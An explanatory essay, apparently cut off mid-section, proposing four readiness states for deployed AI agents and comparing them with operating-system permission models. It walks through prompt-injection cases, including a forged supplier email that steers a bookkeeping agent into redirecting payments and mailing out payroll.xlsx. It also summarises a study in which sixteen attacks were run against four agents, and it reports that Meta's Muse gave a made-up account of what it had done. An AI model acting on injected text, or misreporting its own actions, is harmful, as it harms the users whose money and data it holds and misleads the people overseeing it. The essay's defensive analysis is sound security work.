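# Readiness states for deployed AI agents: installed, enabled, credentialed, executing

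## What a readiness state is, and the four in question

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, browsing the web or sending messages. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, likewise defines an agent as at least one generative model and "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. A tool is an operation that the software offers the model, such as "search the mailbox". The model writes a request to use the tool, and the software carries it out.

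An agent usually needs a credential to act on anything outside itself. A credential is something that another system accepts as proof of authority, such as a password, a key, a token or a logged-in browser session. A sandbox is a limit, enforced by software outside the model, on which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. A permission prompt is a question that the product asks a person before an action goes ahead. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that four used such prompts at least some of the time.

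Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, file or message for an agent to read and follow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

### The four states

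A readiness state is a named condition that determines what a deployed agent can do next without anyone making a further decision. An agent can be installed on a machine but not enabled, enabled but without credentials, or credentialed but not executing.

The four readiness states are installed, enabled, credentialed and executing. Calling an agent *installed* means only that its software is present on a machine or in an organisation's account. An agent is *enabled* when a user, a schedule, an event or another program may start it. It is *credentialed* when it holds or can reach a key, a token, a logged-in session, a grant from the operating system or some other form of authority over something outside itself. It is *executing* when it is running a task and its tool calls take effect.

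The words "can reach" extend the third definition to agents that have no key of their own. An agent is credentialed if it works inside a browser where its user has logged in to a bank. An agent that runs under its user's own account on a laptop is also credentialed because, as NIST points out in *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, it can impersonate the user and act with broad access. The fourth definition excludes rehearsals, in which the software logs the tool calls but carries out none of them.

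Executing is also a state of a particular run of the agent, whereas installed is a state of the software. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares an "agent instance", which has its own user, interaction history and set of tools, to a running process in an operating system. One installed assistant can therefore be executing for one employee and idle for another.

A transition is a move from one readiness state to another. It is upward if more can happen afterwards and downward if less can. An entry condition specifies what must be true, and who must act, before a transition may happen. A default safeguard is a protection that applies in a state unless someone deliberately changes it.

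It is easy to write an entry condition without specifying who must approve entry. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the GPT-4 period, gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld purchasing authority, so each can blame the others. An entry condition for the credentialed state would name in advance which of them must approve entry.

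The question is whether deployments should treat installed, enabled, credentialed and executing as explicit states, each with its own default safeguards and its own rule for entry. No standards body or author proposed these four as a set. Official guidance on agents is still at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST was asking the public which security controls work for agents and how mature those controls are. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors listed the immaturity of the relevant standards among the risks.

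### A bookkeeping assistant, state by state

On Monday, the office manager of a small building firm downloads a bookkeeping assistant to help pay suppliers. The assistant is now installed. This adds the same risk as any new program, that its code is flawed or the copy has been tampered with. No model is running yet, so the assistant cannot misread an invoice or be tricked.

On Tuesday the manager sets the assistant to start whenever a new file arrives in the shared invoices folder. The Australian Signals Directorate calls such a condition a "trigger". The assistant is now enabled, and the manager no longer has to be there when it starts. Anyone who can put a file in the folder can start the assistant, including a supplier who uses the firm's upload form. Without keys it can do little damage, though it might run up computing charges or produce a wrong total that somebody copies into the books.

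On Wednesday the manager signs the assistant in to the firm's mailbox and pastes in a key for the bank account. The assistant is now credentialed, which makes a new harm possible even when it isn't running. Many keys and tokens work for whoever presents them. NIST observes that such keys don't verify the caller's identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who copies the bank key that night can use it from another machine while the assistant is idle.

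When an invoice arrives on Thursday, the assistant starts executing. It reads the invoice, searches the mailbox for the matching order and prepares a payment. Its mistakes can now have consequences outside the firm's own files, since it can pick the wrong payee or pay the same bill twice. Prompt injection also becomes possible, because the assistant is reading text that strangers wrote and can act on it. An email in a supplier's name might contain an instruction to use a different account number. The product's permission mode sets which actions of a running agent need approval and from whom, so it determines whether the money can leave the bank without anyone checking.

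The harms also combine. The folder trigger was close to harmless on Tuesday, but by Thursday it let an outsider start a program with access to the bank, although nobody had changed the trigger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at initial deployment. An intruder later compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and modifies contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

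### Sixteen combinations and a ladder of five

Each of the four names can also stand for a yes-or-no condition. Installed means the software is present, enabled means something is allowed to start it, credentialed means it has authority over something outside itself, and executing means it is running a task. These conditions have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, in the order above, the firm's assistant was at 1000 on Monday and 1111 on Thursday.

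A strict ladder adds a rule that each condition requires the one before it:

executing ⇒ credentialed ⇒ enabled ⇒ installed

If each condition requires all the earlier ones, only five of the sixteen combinations are possible: 0000 (absent), 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. With *n* conditions, this rule allows *n* + 1 of the 2ⁿ combinations. One word is then enough to describe an agent's state, because the highest condition that holds implies all the lower ones. If an agent breaks the rule, a description has to say whether each of the four conditions holds.

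The ladder excludes eleven combinations, and they differ a good deal in kind. Eight of them break one of two rules that are nearly matters of definition. Nothing can start an agent that is not there, and an agent does not normally run unless someone has allowed something to start it. (The second rule can fail for a while, if someone switches an agent off in the middle of a task and the task carries on.) The other three are quite ordinary situations:

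| Combination | What it looks like for the bookkeeping assistant |
|---|---|
| 0010 | The firm has deleted the assistant, but the bank still accepts its key. |
| 1010 | The manager has switched the assistant off and left the key in its settings. |
| 1101 | The assistant adds up an invoice that a user hands to it, and has no keys at all. |

All three involve the credential. Installing an agent, allowing it to start and running it come in a natural order, but the agent can get or keep authority over outside systems at almost any point in that order. The ladder also fixes the order of decisions. Someone could turn on four independent conditions in 4! = 24 orders, only one of which follows the ladder. A manager who pastes in the bank key during installation, before allowing the assistant to start, is following one of the other 23.

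### Lifecycle stages, autonomy levels and ability

Many products already give each agent a status, usually a lifecycle stage that records how far the organisation has got in building, using or retiring the agent. For example, the documentation for Gloo's agent management platform describes an agent as a draft while someone is configuring it, active once it is available for deployment, suspended during an incident or a budget overrun, and archived at the end. It lists six permitted moves between these stages. A suspended agent can become active again once someone has resolved the problem, but an archived agent cannot return.

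An agent's lifecycle stage does not determine its readiness state. To move from draft to active on Gloo's platform, an agent needs a name, a prompt, a model and a governance tier. It does not need a credential, so two active agents may differ in whether they have one, which was the difference that mattered most on Wednesday night. Gloo also treats deployment as separate from lifecycle stage, so the same active agent can be live on one gateway and undeployed on another.

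Vendors do not agree on the stages either. Okta, an identity-management company, has three states: staged, active and inactive. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.3.0*, a software library for governing agents, has eight, including one for the period when the system is replacing an agent's credentials.

Autonomy levels grade how much a person supervises the agent's work. *CAGE-1* (2026), an evaluation scheme for companies, has five "deployment readiness levels" of broadly this kind. An agent at Level 2 needs human approval before each execution, and it may be running or switched off at a given moment.

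A model's capability is separate from its readiness state. A mediocre model with the key to the building firm's bank account can empty it, while a model that could run a large company's accounts poses little danger to the balance if it has no key. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) similarly distinguishes capability, which is what an agent can do under test, from readiness, but it uses "readiness" to mean fitness for deployment, with monitoring, ownership and a way to undo mistakes all in place. The four readiness states don't imply that an agent is fit for deployment. The assistant was credentialed on Wednesday whether or not it was wise to give it the bank key.

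### Least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The idea that a program should start with little authority and gain more only for a reason is much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. In their view, a design that breaks one of these principles deserves careful review but may still be acceptable.

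Their principle of least privilege is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The bookkeeping assistant needs to read invoices and draft a payment, but it doesn't need to delete mail or have access to the bank between tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the principle to agents, proposing that permissions should follow the current task and that any increase in access should require explicit authorisation rather than being inherited from the permissions the agent received at deployment.

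It is hard to limit an agent's access to the tools its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the task requires them. One technical difficulty is that an engineer can't list what the agent needs until someone sets the task. An engineer can make that list for a conventional payroll program because it does one known job, whereas a language model can stand in for many different programs.

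The principle of fail-safe defaults determines what happens when nobody has made a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder state it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", meaning that the system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which access is allowed. They favor this rule because it makes mistakes easier to notice. If the firm lists the folders its assistant may open and forgets one, the assistant fails, somebody complains, and the manager corrects the list. If the firm instead lists the folders the assistant may *not* open and forgets payroll, the assistant keeps working and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Applied to readiness states, the principle would leave an agent in the lower state until someone acts to raise it.

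A third principle, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, so any system that saves time by reusing an earlier answer is suspect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same weakness in agents: if the system checks permissions only at start-up, an intruder can exploit a stale "allow". An entry condition may likewise stop holding after it has been checked.

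Saltzer and Schroeder thought that changes to permissions complicate a system far more than a fixed set of permissions does. They used the word "prescript", an early relative of the entry condition, for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. They also showed how such a rule can fail. To answer the question "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?", it is not enough to check O'Hara's present access, because O'Hara might be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on up the chain. Likewise, if the bookkeeping assistant can edit the settings file that lists its own permissions, or start another program that can, it can make the upward transition by itself, whatever the entry condition requires of the manager.

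## How operating systems separate presence, permission and action

Phones, browsers, servers and desktop computers already distinguish between a program that is present, one that may start and one that may access private data. In the older arrangement, which Unix-like systems still use underneath, a program can do whatever the user who started it can do. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains why this became too coarse for the Mac. A user wants the mail program to open every email, but this arrangement also lets a note-taking app or photo editor running under the same account open them. Later systems added ways to distinguish between programs run by the same user.

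### Android apps

Android has put newly installed apps in a "stopped" state since version 3.1, released in 2011. Android sends broadcast messages about events such as the phone finishing startup, and an app can register to start in the background when one arrives. By default, Android doesn't deliver these messages to stopped apps, so an app that someone has downloaded but never opened can't start itself when the phone boots. Opening the app ends the stopped state, and the "Force stop" button in the phone's settings restores it. Another program can override the default by marking a message for delivery to stopped apps too.

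A stopped app is installed but not enabled. The user's only decision is to open it, which runs it now and allows it to start by itself later.

Android now grants access to private data separately from installation. Until 2015, it showed a list of permissions at installation, and the user had to accept all of them or do without the app. Since Android 6, an app still declares in advance what it might need, but it can use the camera, contacts, location and other sensitive data and features only if it asks while running and the user agrees. Android 11 added an "Only this time" option, and recent versions revoke permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months.

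Android enforces these choices outside the app, so an app can't get around them by changing its own code. Each app runs under its own Linux user ID, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses that ID to stop it from opening other apps' private files. To read the contacts, an app has to go through a system service, which checks whether the app has permission.

Some permissions involve no decision by the user. For example, an app that declares internet access gets it at installation. This default matters for an agent because, if the user later lets it read their contacts, it already has the internet access it needs to send that private data elsewhere.

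### Browser extensions

A browser extension, a small program that adds features to a web browser, lists the permissions it requests, such as reading the pages a user visits. It can reach pages, tabs and cookies only through functions the browser provides. Because extensions normally update automatically, a developer could win consent for a modest version and expand its access later, so browsers check permissions at each update. If a new version of a Chrome extension requests permissions that call for a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Firefox keeps the old version running until the user agrees to the new one.

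Both browsers require a new decision before an extension gains more authority, much as an entry condition for the credentialed state would. But the check depends on a change in the list of permissions. If an extension can already read every page, an update could make it copy those pages to a stranger's server without triggering the check. The browser also doesn't control a separate desktop program that exchanges messages with an extension, as happens over the browser bridge that Claude Desktop installs.

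### Linux services

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and supervise services, which are background programs such as web servers. Each service has a small configuration file. Systemd separately tracks whether the service should start automatically and whether it is running now.

| State | What it means | What can start the service |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | The configuration file is present, but nothing ties it to start-up | An administrator, or another service that depends on it |
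| Enabled | Links tie the service to an event, such as booting | The same, and also that event |
| Masked | A link to an empty device stands in for the configuration file | Nothing, until an administrator removes the mask |
| Active | The service is running | Already started |

Enabling a service and starting it are separate steps, so a service can be enabled but inactive, or disabled but active. Another service can still start a disabled one, and an administrator who wants to prevent that has to mask it. Disabling or masking a service doesn't stop a copy that is already running unless the administrator asks for that too.

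Linux distributions can use the same service manager with opposite defaults. Debian normally enables and starts a service as soon as someone installs its package, so one command both installs and starts it. Fedora leaves most services disabled until an administrator enables them.

Systemd can also give a service access to a secret only while the service is running. An administrator can have systemd place a database password in a private directory when the service starts and remove that directory when the service stops. The original copy stays wherever the administrator stored it, encrypted if the administrator chose that, but the service itself keeps no credential between runs. With this setup, the bookkeeping assistant's bank key would have been stored outside the assistant's own settings on Wednesday night.

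### macOS privacy grants

Apple's privacy system for the Mac, TCC (Transparency, Consent and Control), attaches rules to each app. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) describes these rules as separate from ordinary file permissions, and both must allow an action before an app can take it. TCC protects places such as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

*TCC and the Platform Sandbox Policy* describes two layers of camera protection. The software library that apps normally use for the camera checks whether the app has permission. A developer could bypass the library and access the hardware directly, so a system-wide sandbox policy covers that route and triggers the same permission prompt.

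Some user actions count as consent. If a user picks a document in the normal "Open" window, the app can usually edit it without a further prompt, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) explains. Command-line tools have no such window, and macOS generally applies the privacy settings of the app that launched them, usually Terminal. Many coding agents run in Terminal, and a user who gave Terminal broad access for a backup script has also given that access to any agent started there later.

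Full Disk Access is the broadest file permission. It lets an app past most folder protections so that a backup program, for example, can copy everything. The user has to turn it on in the system settings, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2025) reports that developers have had no good way to make an app request it or check whether it has been granted. It has still become a common fix for access problems. The company's explainer recommends it as usually the simplest fix, but warns that many apps can end up with access they don't need.

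On macOS, a program with Full Disk Access could alter the user's privacy database and so give itself further permissions. This is a direct counterpart to Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara, who might be able to change the permissions on a file. macOS 27 moved the database to a protected location, according to an account that the Mac developer Tsai reproduces in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. One reader found that a program could still write to the database if the Mac's owner had switched off System Integrity Protection, which guards the system's own files.

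### The Muse dispute

In September 2026, *Inc.* columnist Jason Aten reported that Meta's agent Muse had read private messages on his Mac without permission. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, denied this, saying the company did not believe Muse had read them without the user's consent. Lovejoy (2026), in *Yeah, don’t give Meta’s Muse app access to your Mac*, took the episode as a reason to refuse Muse access altogether.

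Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, tested whether an app like Muse could read conversations stored by the Messages app. Reece develops Micro.blog, a Mac app that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox, and added code to it that tried to open the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt because Micro.blog did not have Full Disk Access. Reece then considered whether Muse could instead control another app that had this permission, such as Terminal. A prototype of this caused macOS to ask the user for confirmation, and Reece thought Aten would have noticed the prompt.

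The test is good evidence that an app can't read Messages by these two routes unless the user has agreed to something, but it can't show what Aten had agreed to. Muse's own account didn't help, because Reece concluded that its first explanation, that it had read the columnist's notifications, was made up. Reece was fairly confident that Muse does not read messages without permission, but found it very hard to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. A dated record of each permission Muse received, and of the action that granted it, would have narrowed the dispute a good deal.

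### Apple's changes to Full Disk Access

A few days later, Apple told developers that it planned to let users grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Voorhees, 2026, *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*). Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple had given no date or details of how the controls would work. Apple said it was concerned that some developers' use of the permission put people's email, messages, files and web history at risk, and that those people might not realise this when they turned it on. An app that can read messages also exposes the people who wrote to its user, who have not agreed to this access.

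The first version of the controls appeared on 16 November, in the second beta of macOS 27.3, and they were still in beta as of early December 2026. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure. The default button, "Choose Folders", limits the app to folders that the user selects. To grant full access, the user must instead choose "Bypass System Protections", click a red "OK" for each type of data at risk, turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

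The beta also divides an even wider permission, a single switch that in macOS 27.2 lets an app read and send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a report that Apple is splitting it into one permission for assistive technologies and another for apps that automate tasks. A user could, for example, let an automation tool control Mail but keep it out of Messages.

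These changes make the conditions for granting new permissions much stricter, but permissions that users granted earlier remain in effect. An agent that had Full Disk Access in October would still have it after the update, without anyone making a new decision. The user would at least have a reminder, since the beta lists the apps with Full Disk Access in the menu bar (Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

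Tsai's main complaint was that an app still had no way to tell macOS which folders it needed, so its developer had to write instructions for the user to follow in the settings. Apple seems to have addressed this in the third beta. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that apps can now request particular sensitive folders, and *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) says the prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could reach. Tsai also wanted an option to give an app read-only access to data.

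Viticci raises a different objection: Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, has comparable access without going through this procedure or appearing in the list. If so, the stricter entry condition applies only to other companies' agents, and a Mac comes with one agent already credentialed. Viticci also expects experienced users to click through the warnings and give agents such as Codex or Claude full access, but still considers the new system better than the old one for most people.

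### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft has gone further than Apple in treating agents as distinct from apps. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) describes running an agent's actions under a separate agent account, so that the system can distinguish them from the user's own. Windows creates these accounts only when a user turns on a feature called agent workspace. The feature's support page, *Experimental Agentic Features*, describes the workspace as a separate Windows session in which an agent can use apps while the user works in another.

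Giving the agent a separate account makes it easier to apply ordinary access rules to it without restricting its user, and to tell from a log which of them opened a file. In a dispute like the one over Muse, such a log would be better evidence than the agent's explanation.

The account doesn't determine which of the user's files the agent can open, and Microsoft's first description of this was confusing. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows forum, reproduces the earlier wording. When the setting was on, Windows would give an agent that needed files read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Videos, Pictures and Music. The wording described no way to limit this access except turning the whole feature off. As described, one switch both enabled installed agents and gave them authority over most people's personal files.

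Microsoft revised the page in December 2025 after questions from a news site. According to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025), the company now says that turning on the feature doesn't by itself let an agent read those files, and that each agent needs the user's separate consent. *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access* (Mills, 2026) lists the choices as always allowing access, asking each time, or never allowing it. Consent still covers all six folders together, so a user can't allow Documents and refuse Pictures.

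Enabling and credentialing are now separate decisions in this feature, which is still experimental and off by default. But according to the forum guide's version of the page, agents can open any folder that all signed-in users can open and, by default, use any app available to everyone on the computer. The separation is therefore incomplete, because an enabled agent has some authority even without folder consent.

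### The confused deputy and object capabilities

Even a carefully chosen folder permission determines only what an agent may access, not whose wishes the agent is carrying out when it does.

Norm Hardy named this problem in his 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler at a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators let the compiler write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

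The bookkeeping assistant can fail in the same way:

1. A stranger sends an email that looks like a supplier's and asks for a reply with the file `payroll.xlsx` attached, "to confirm our records".
2. The model takes this as part of its job and requests the file. The operating system checks whether the assistant may read it. The manager has given the assistant the Documents folder, so the answer is yes.
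3. The model requests that the reply go out. The mail server checks whether the assistant may send email, and the answer is again yes.

The stranger could neither open the file nor send mail from the firm's account. Both checks nevertheless gave the correct answer to the question they were built for. If *G* is the set of permissions that the manager granted, the rule is:

allow(*program*, *action*, *name*) ⇔ (*program*, *action*, *name*) ∈ *G*

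This rule doesn't refer to the stranger. The assistant combined the file name from the email with the authority from the manager.

An object capability keeps the name and the authority together. It is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A program can act on something only if it holds a reference *c* to that thing:

allow(*program*, *action*, *c*) ⇔ *program* holds *c*, and *c* permits *action*

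Under this rule, Hardy's user would have had to hand the compiler a reference to the output file. The user had no reference to the billing file that allowed writing, so there would have been nothing to hand over. Similarly, the software that starts the bookkeeping task could give the assistant references to one invoice, the matching order and a draft payment. The words "payroll.xlsx" in an email would then be only words. (A capability in this sense has nothing to do with what a model is able to do.)

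Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues presented in 2010, adds this approach to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then makes a system call to enter "capability mode". From then on, it can't open a file by its full path or connect to a new address. It can use only the references it already holds or those that another program passes to it. No system call lets it leave capability mode, and any process it starts is in that mode too. This order is useful for the network tool tcpdump, which opens the network device, enters capability mode, and only then starts interpreting packets from strangers. In terms of readiness states, the program makes an irreversible downward transition by itself.

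The seL4 kernel controls all access through object capabilities, which are references that carry access rights. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. The kernel stores the capabilities itself, so a program can use the ones it holds but can't forge others. A program can pass on a copy with fewer rights, and whoever controls the original can revoke that copy and any copies made from it. In newer versions, even processor time requires a capability. A program can therefore be credentialed but not executing, because it can hold authority over other things while the kernel prevents it from running until another program lends it processor time.

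Agents fit this pattern less well than tcpdump does. The device tcpdump needs is determined before it reads any packets, whereas the order the assistant needs to look up may be identified only in the invoice. A separate program could look up the order and pass back a reference, but it would have to judge a request that a stranger's text might have prompted. Object capabilities also don't prevent an agent from misusing the references it holds. If the draft payment accepts any account number, a forged invoice can still redirect the money. A reference that could pay only the account on file for that supplier would prevent this, but somebody has to design it for the task.

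### Programs whose behaviour is not fixed

Most of these systems ask a person to make a decision about a program, which works if the program's behaviour is reasonably stable. Someone who lets a photo editor open the Pictures folder can expect it to keep editing photos, at least until an update. This is why browsers check extensions again when they are updated.

An agent's behaviour can change without an update. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine, and three similar agents. Users extend these agents with "skills", written descriptions of how to do something. The model selects which tools to use while it is running, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and what else the model has read. The agents also keep memories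 that affect later tasks, and OpenClaw-style agents can install new skills or modify their own code. A permission may therefore apply to something quite different a month after the user grants it.

Operating systems also rely on separating instructions from data. Modern computers can mark an area of memory as data and block anything in it from running as code. Language models have no reliable equivalent, because a web page and a user's request both reach the model as text. Pirch and colleagues regard defences against prompt injection as attempts to build this separation, and note that none is yet robust enough to be an enforced boundary.

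Consent by gesture has a related weakness, because an agent that controls the screen can itself make a choice in the "Open" window, which macOS treats as evidence of what the user wants. According to Apple's platform security guide, accessibility and automation features require permission for a similar reason, to help ensure that they don't circumvent other protections.

Pirch and colleagues propose securing agents without relying on the model's good behaviour. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user of an operating system, its tools are system calls, and the software that runs the agent is the kernel. A kernel has to enforce its rules even when a user has been tricked. But the agents they studied often handled the model's requests, tools, memory and file access at the same level of trust, and some of the security rules were just instructions to the model.

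The researchers tested this with sixteen attacks on each agent, delivered through either a malicious skill or a messaging account. They ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset before every test, and a monitor in the Linux kernel recorded what the agent did. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | Design | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
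|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Built for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |

These totals aren't a ranking of overall safety, since the attacks differ in severity and some of IronClaw's resistance comes from having fewer features. The choice of model seems to have mattered little. The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model, and when the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, some after rewording.

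Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Five of the attacks tried to cross from the agent into protected parts of the system, for example to steal credentials or rewrite the agent's configuration. All five worked against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One worked against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw and none against Nanobot. But Nanobot's sandbox is also off by default. The researchers had turned it on because the project's documentation recommends doing so, and a user who only installed Nanobot would not have had that protection.

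Two attacks succeeded against all four agents. In one, a person who could message the agent obtained another user's conversation. In the other, the agent sent messages to outsiders, although it was designed only to reply to people who had written to it. These agents are meant to send messages, so a sandbox that protects files and settings still lets them do so. Pirch and colleagues suggest that the software around the model should also restrict which accounts each skill may contact.

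## Installed: what a dormant agent should be able to do

An agent that is only installed should pose little risk, as was true of the bookkeeping assistant on the Monday the office manager downloaded it. But installers often do more than copy files. They can register the new program with other programs, arrange for it to start later, or run a script that installs something else. So even when two programs are both idle, one of them may need only a single click to start acting.

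### The Claude Desktop browser bridge

In April 2026 the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff found an unfamiliar file from Anthropic in one of the Brave browser's folders. Hanff had installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac app, but none of the company's browser extensions. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* describes the discovery.

The file was a registration for native messaging, a standard way for a browser extension to exchange messages with a program on the computer. Google's *Native messaging* explains how it works in Chrome, and Brave and several other browsers share the same underlying code:

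1. A desktop app saves a small file, called a manifest, where the browser will look for it. The manifest gives the location of a helper program and lists the extensions that may use it.
2. An extension on that list asks to connect. It must also have declared that it uses native messaging.
3. The browser starts the helper as a separate process and passes messages between the two.

The helper runs outside the browser's sandbox. According to text/plain's *Web-to-App Communication* (2020), a post by a Microsoft browser specialist, it has the full privileges of the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. Web pages can contact it only through an extension.

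Anthropic's manifest listed three extensions, and Hanff had none of them. Brave would have started the helper only if one of them had called it, so the helper was not running, as Hanff acknowledged.

On a second machine, Hanff found identical manifests for seven browsers: Chrome, Brave, Edge, Chromium, Arc, Vivaldi and Opera. Only Chrome and Brave were in the Applications folder. (Hanff counts four absent browsers, but the listing shows five.) Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation. Hanff concluded that the app rewrites the manifests at every launch, so a user who deletes them will get them back.

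The bridge had an ordinary purpose, which was to let users start a task in Claude Desktop and have it handle the work in the browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) announced this feature on 18 December 2025. The oldest manifest on Hanff's second machine dates from two days later.

### Is a dormant bridge harmful?

Hanff answers that "dormant capability is not safe capability." If an attacker took over one of the three extensions, perhaps through a malicious update, the extension could immediately call a program outside the sandbox. Hanff argues that without the registration, the attacker would first have to write a manifest, which would trigger a prompt or require higher privileges.

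Hanff's own evidence undercuts part of this. Claude Desktop wrote seven manifests without any prompt, so other software running under the same account could presumably do so too. The registration therefore gives little help to malware already on the computer. It does help an attacker who controls only an extension, because the browser's sandbox stops extensions from writing such files. Anyone who had deliberately linked the extension to Claude Desktop would face that risk anyway, so the extra risk falls on people who have the extension but never wanted the link. Some of them may not have chosen the extension either, because employers can deploy it through Chrome's management tools, according to Anthropic's guide for administrators.

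It is also unclear how much an attacker could do through the helper. Hanff lists powers such as filling in forms and using websites where the user is logged in, but the list comes from the documentation for Claude Code, a separate Anthropic product with its own bridge. The prompt injection rates that Hanff quotes, 23.6% without defences and 11.2% with them, date from the extension's launch in 2025. They measure attacks on an agent that is already browsing, so they don't apply to a machine without the extension.

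Hanff's point about consent holds up better. Someone who later installs the extension in Brave agrees only to the extension, but the same click would complete its connection to a program with the user's full privileges, which nobody had asked the user about. A decision about one part of the system would enable another part as a side effect.

Outside opinion varied widely. Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026) called this "highly dangerous silent behavior", while the legal technology company Darrow objected that "not every hidden-looking file is evidence of harm". Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) rejected the word "spyware", since the bridge does nothing without a matching extension, but found that the registration gives attackers more to aim at and said Anthropic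 should have told users about it. This middle position fits the evidence best, since Hanff presents the attacks as scenarios and doesn't claim any have happened.

The registration could also cause problems without an attacker. A troubleshooting guide from the security firm Trail of Bits describes a conflict between the Claude Desktop bridge and the one that Claude Code registers. Even if a developer had never used the Claude Desktop bridge, it could break the Claude Code one.

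### What Anthropic did next

Malwarebytes asked Anthropic for comment but had received no response when it published on 22 April. Hanff then published a formal demand that Anthropic remove the manifests and not write them again until the user installs the extension. That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post* reproduces the demand. By Hanff's account on That Privacy Guy, the app was still writing the manifests on 27 April, when Hanff complained to Malta's data protection authority. On 5 May that authority passed the complaint to its Irish counterpart without deciding whether the bridge was lawful.

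Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser, added to Claude Desktop in August, that needs no extension and shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to. This gives Claude Desktop another way to use the web and makes the bridge less necessary, although Anthropic presented it as a new feature and not as an answer to Hanff.

Claude Code already handles its own bridge more carefully. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, Claude Code writes the bridge's manifest the first time the user enables the Chrome integration. A settings file in a downloaded project can't turn the integration on. Waiting to write the manifest causes little inconvenience. Chrome reads it at startup, so the user may have to restart the browser once.

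Summarize's *Chrome enterprise* explains that a personal installation of the browser extension starts without permission to use native messaging, and that Chrome asks for it only after the user chooses a feature that needs the local program.

### Cline 2.3.0 and OpenClaw

Hanff had at least chosen to install Claude Desktop, but in February 2026 an install script put an agent on the machines of people who had not asked for it.

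Cline is an open-source coding agent. Developers can install its command-line version with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. An npm package can include an install script, which runs automatically during installation with the permissions of whoever is installing the package. Someone who only means to put a package on a machine may therefore also run code that its publisher chose.

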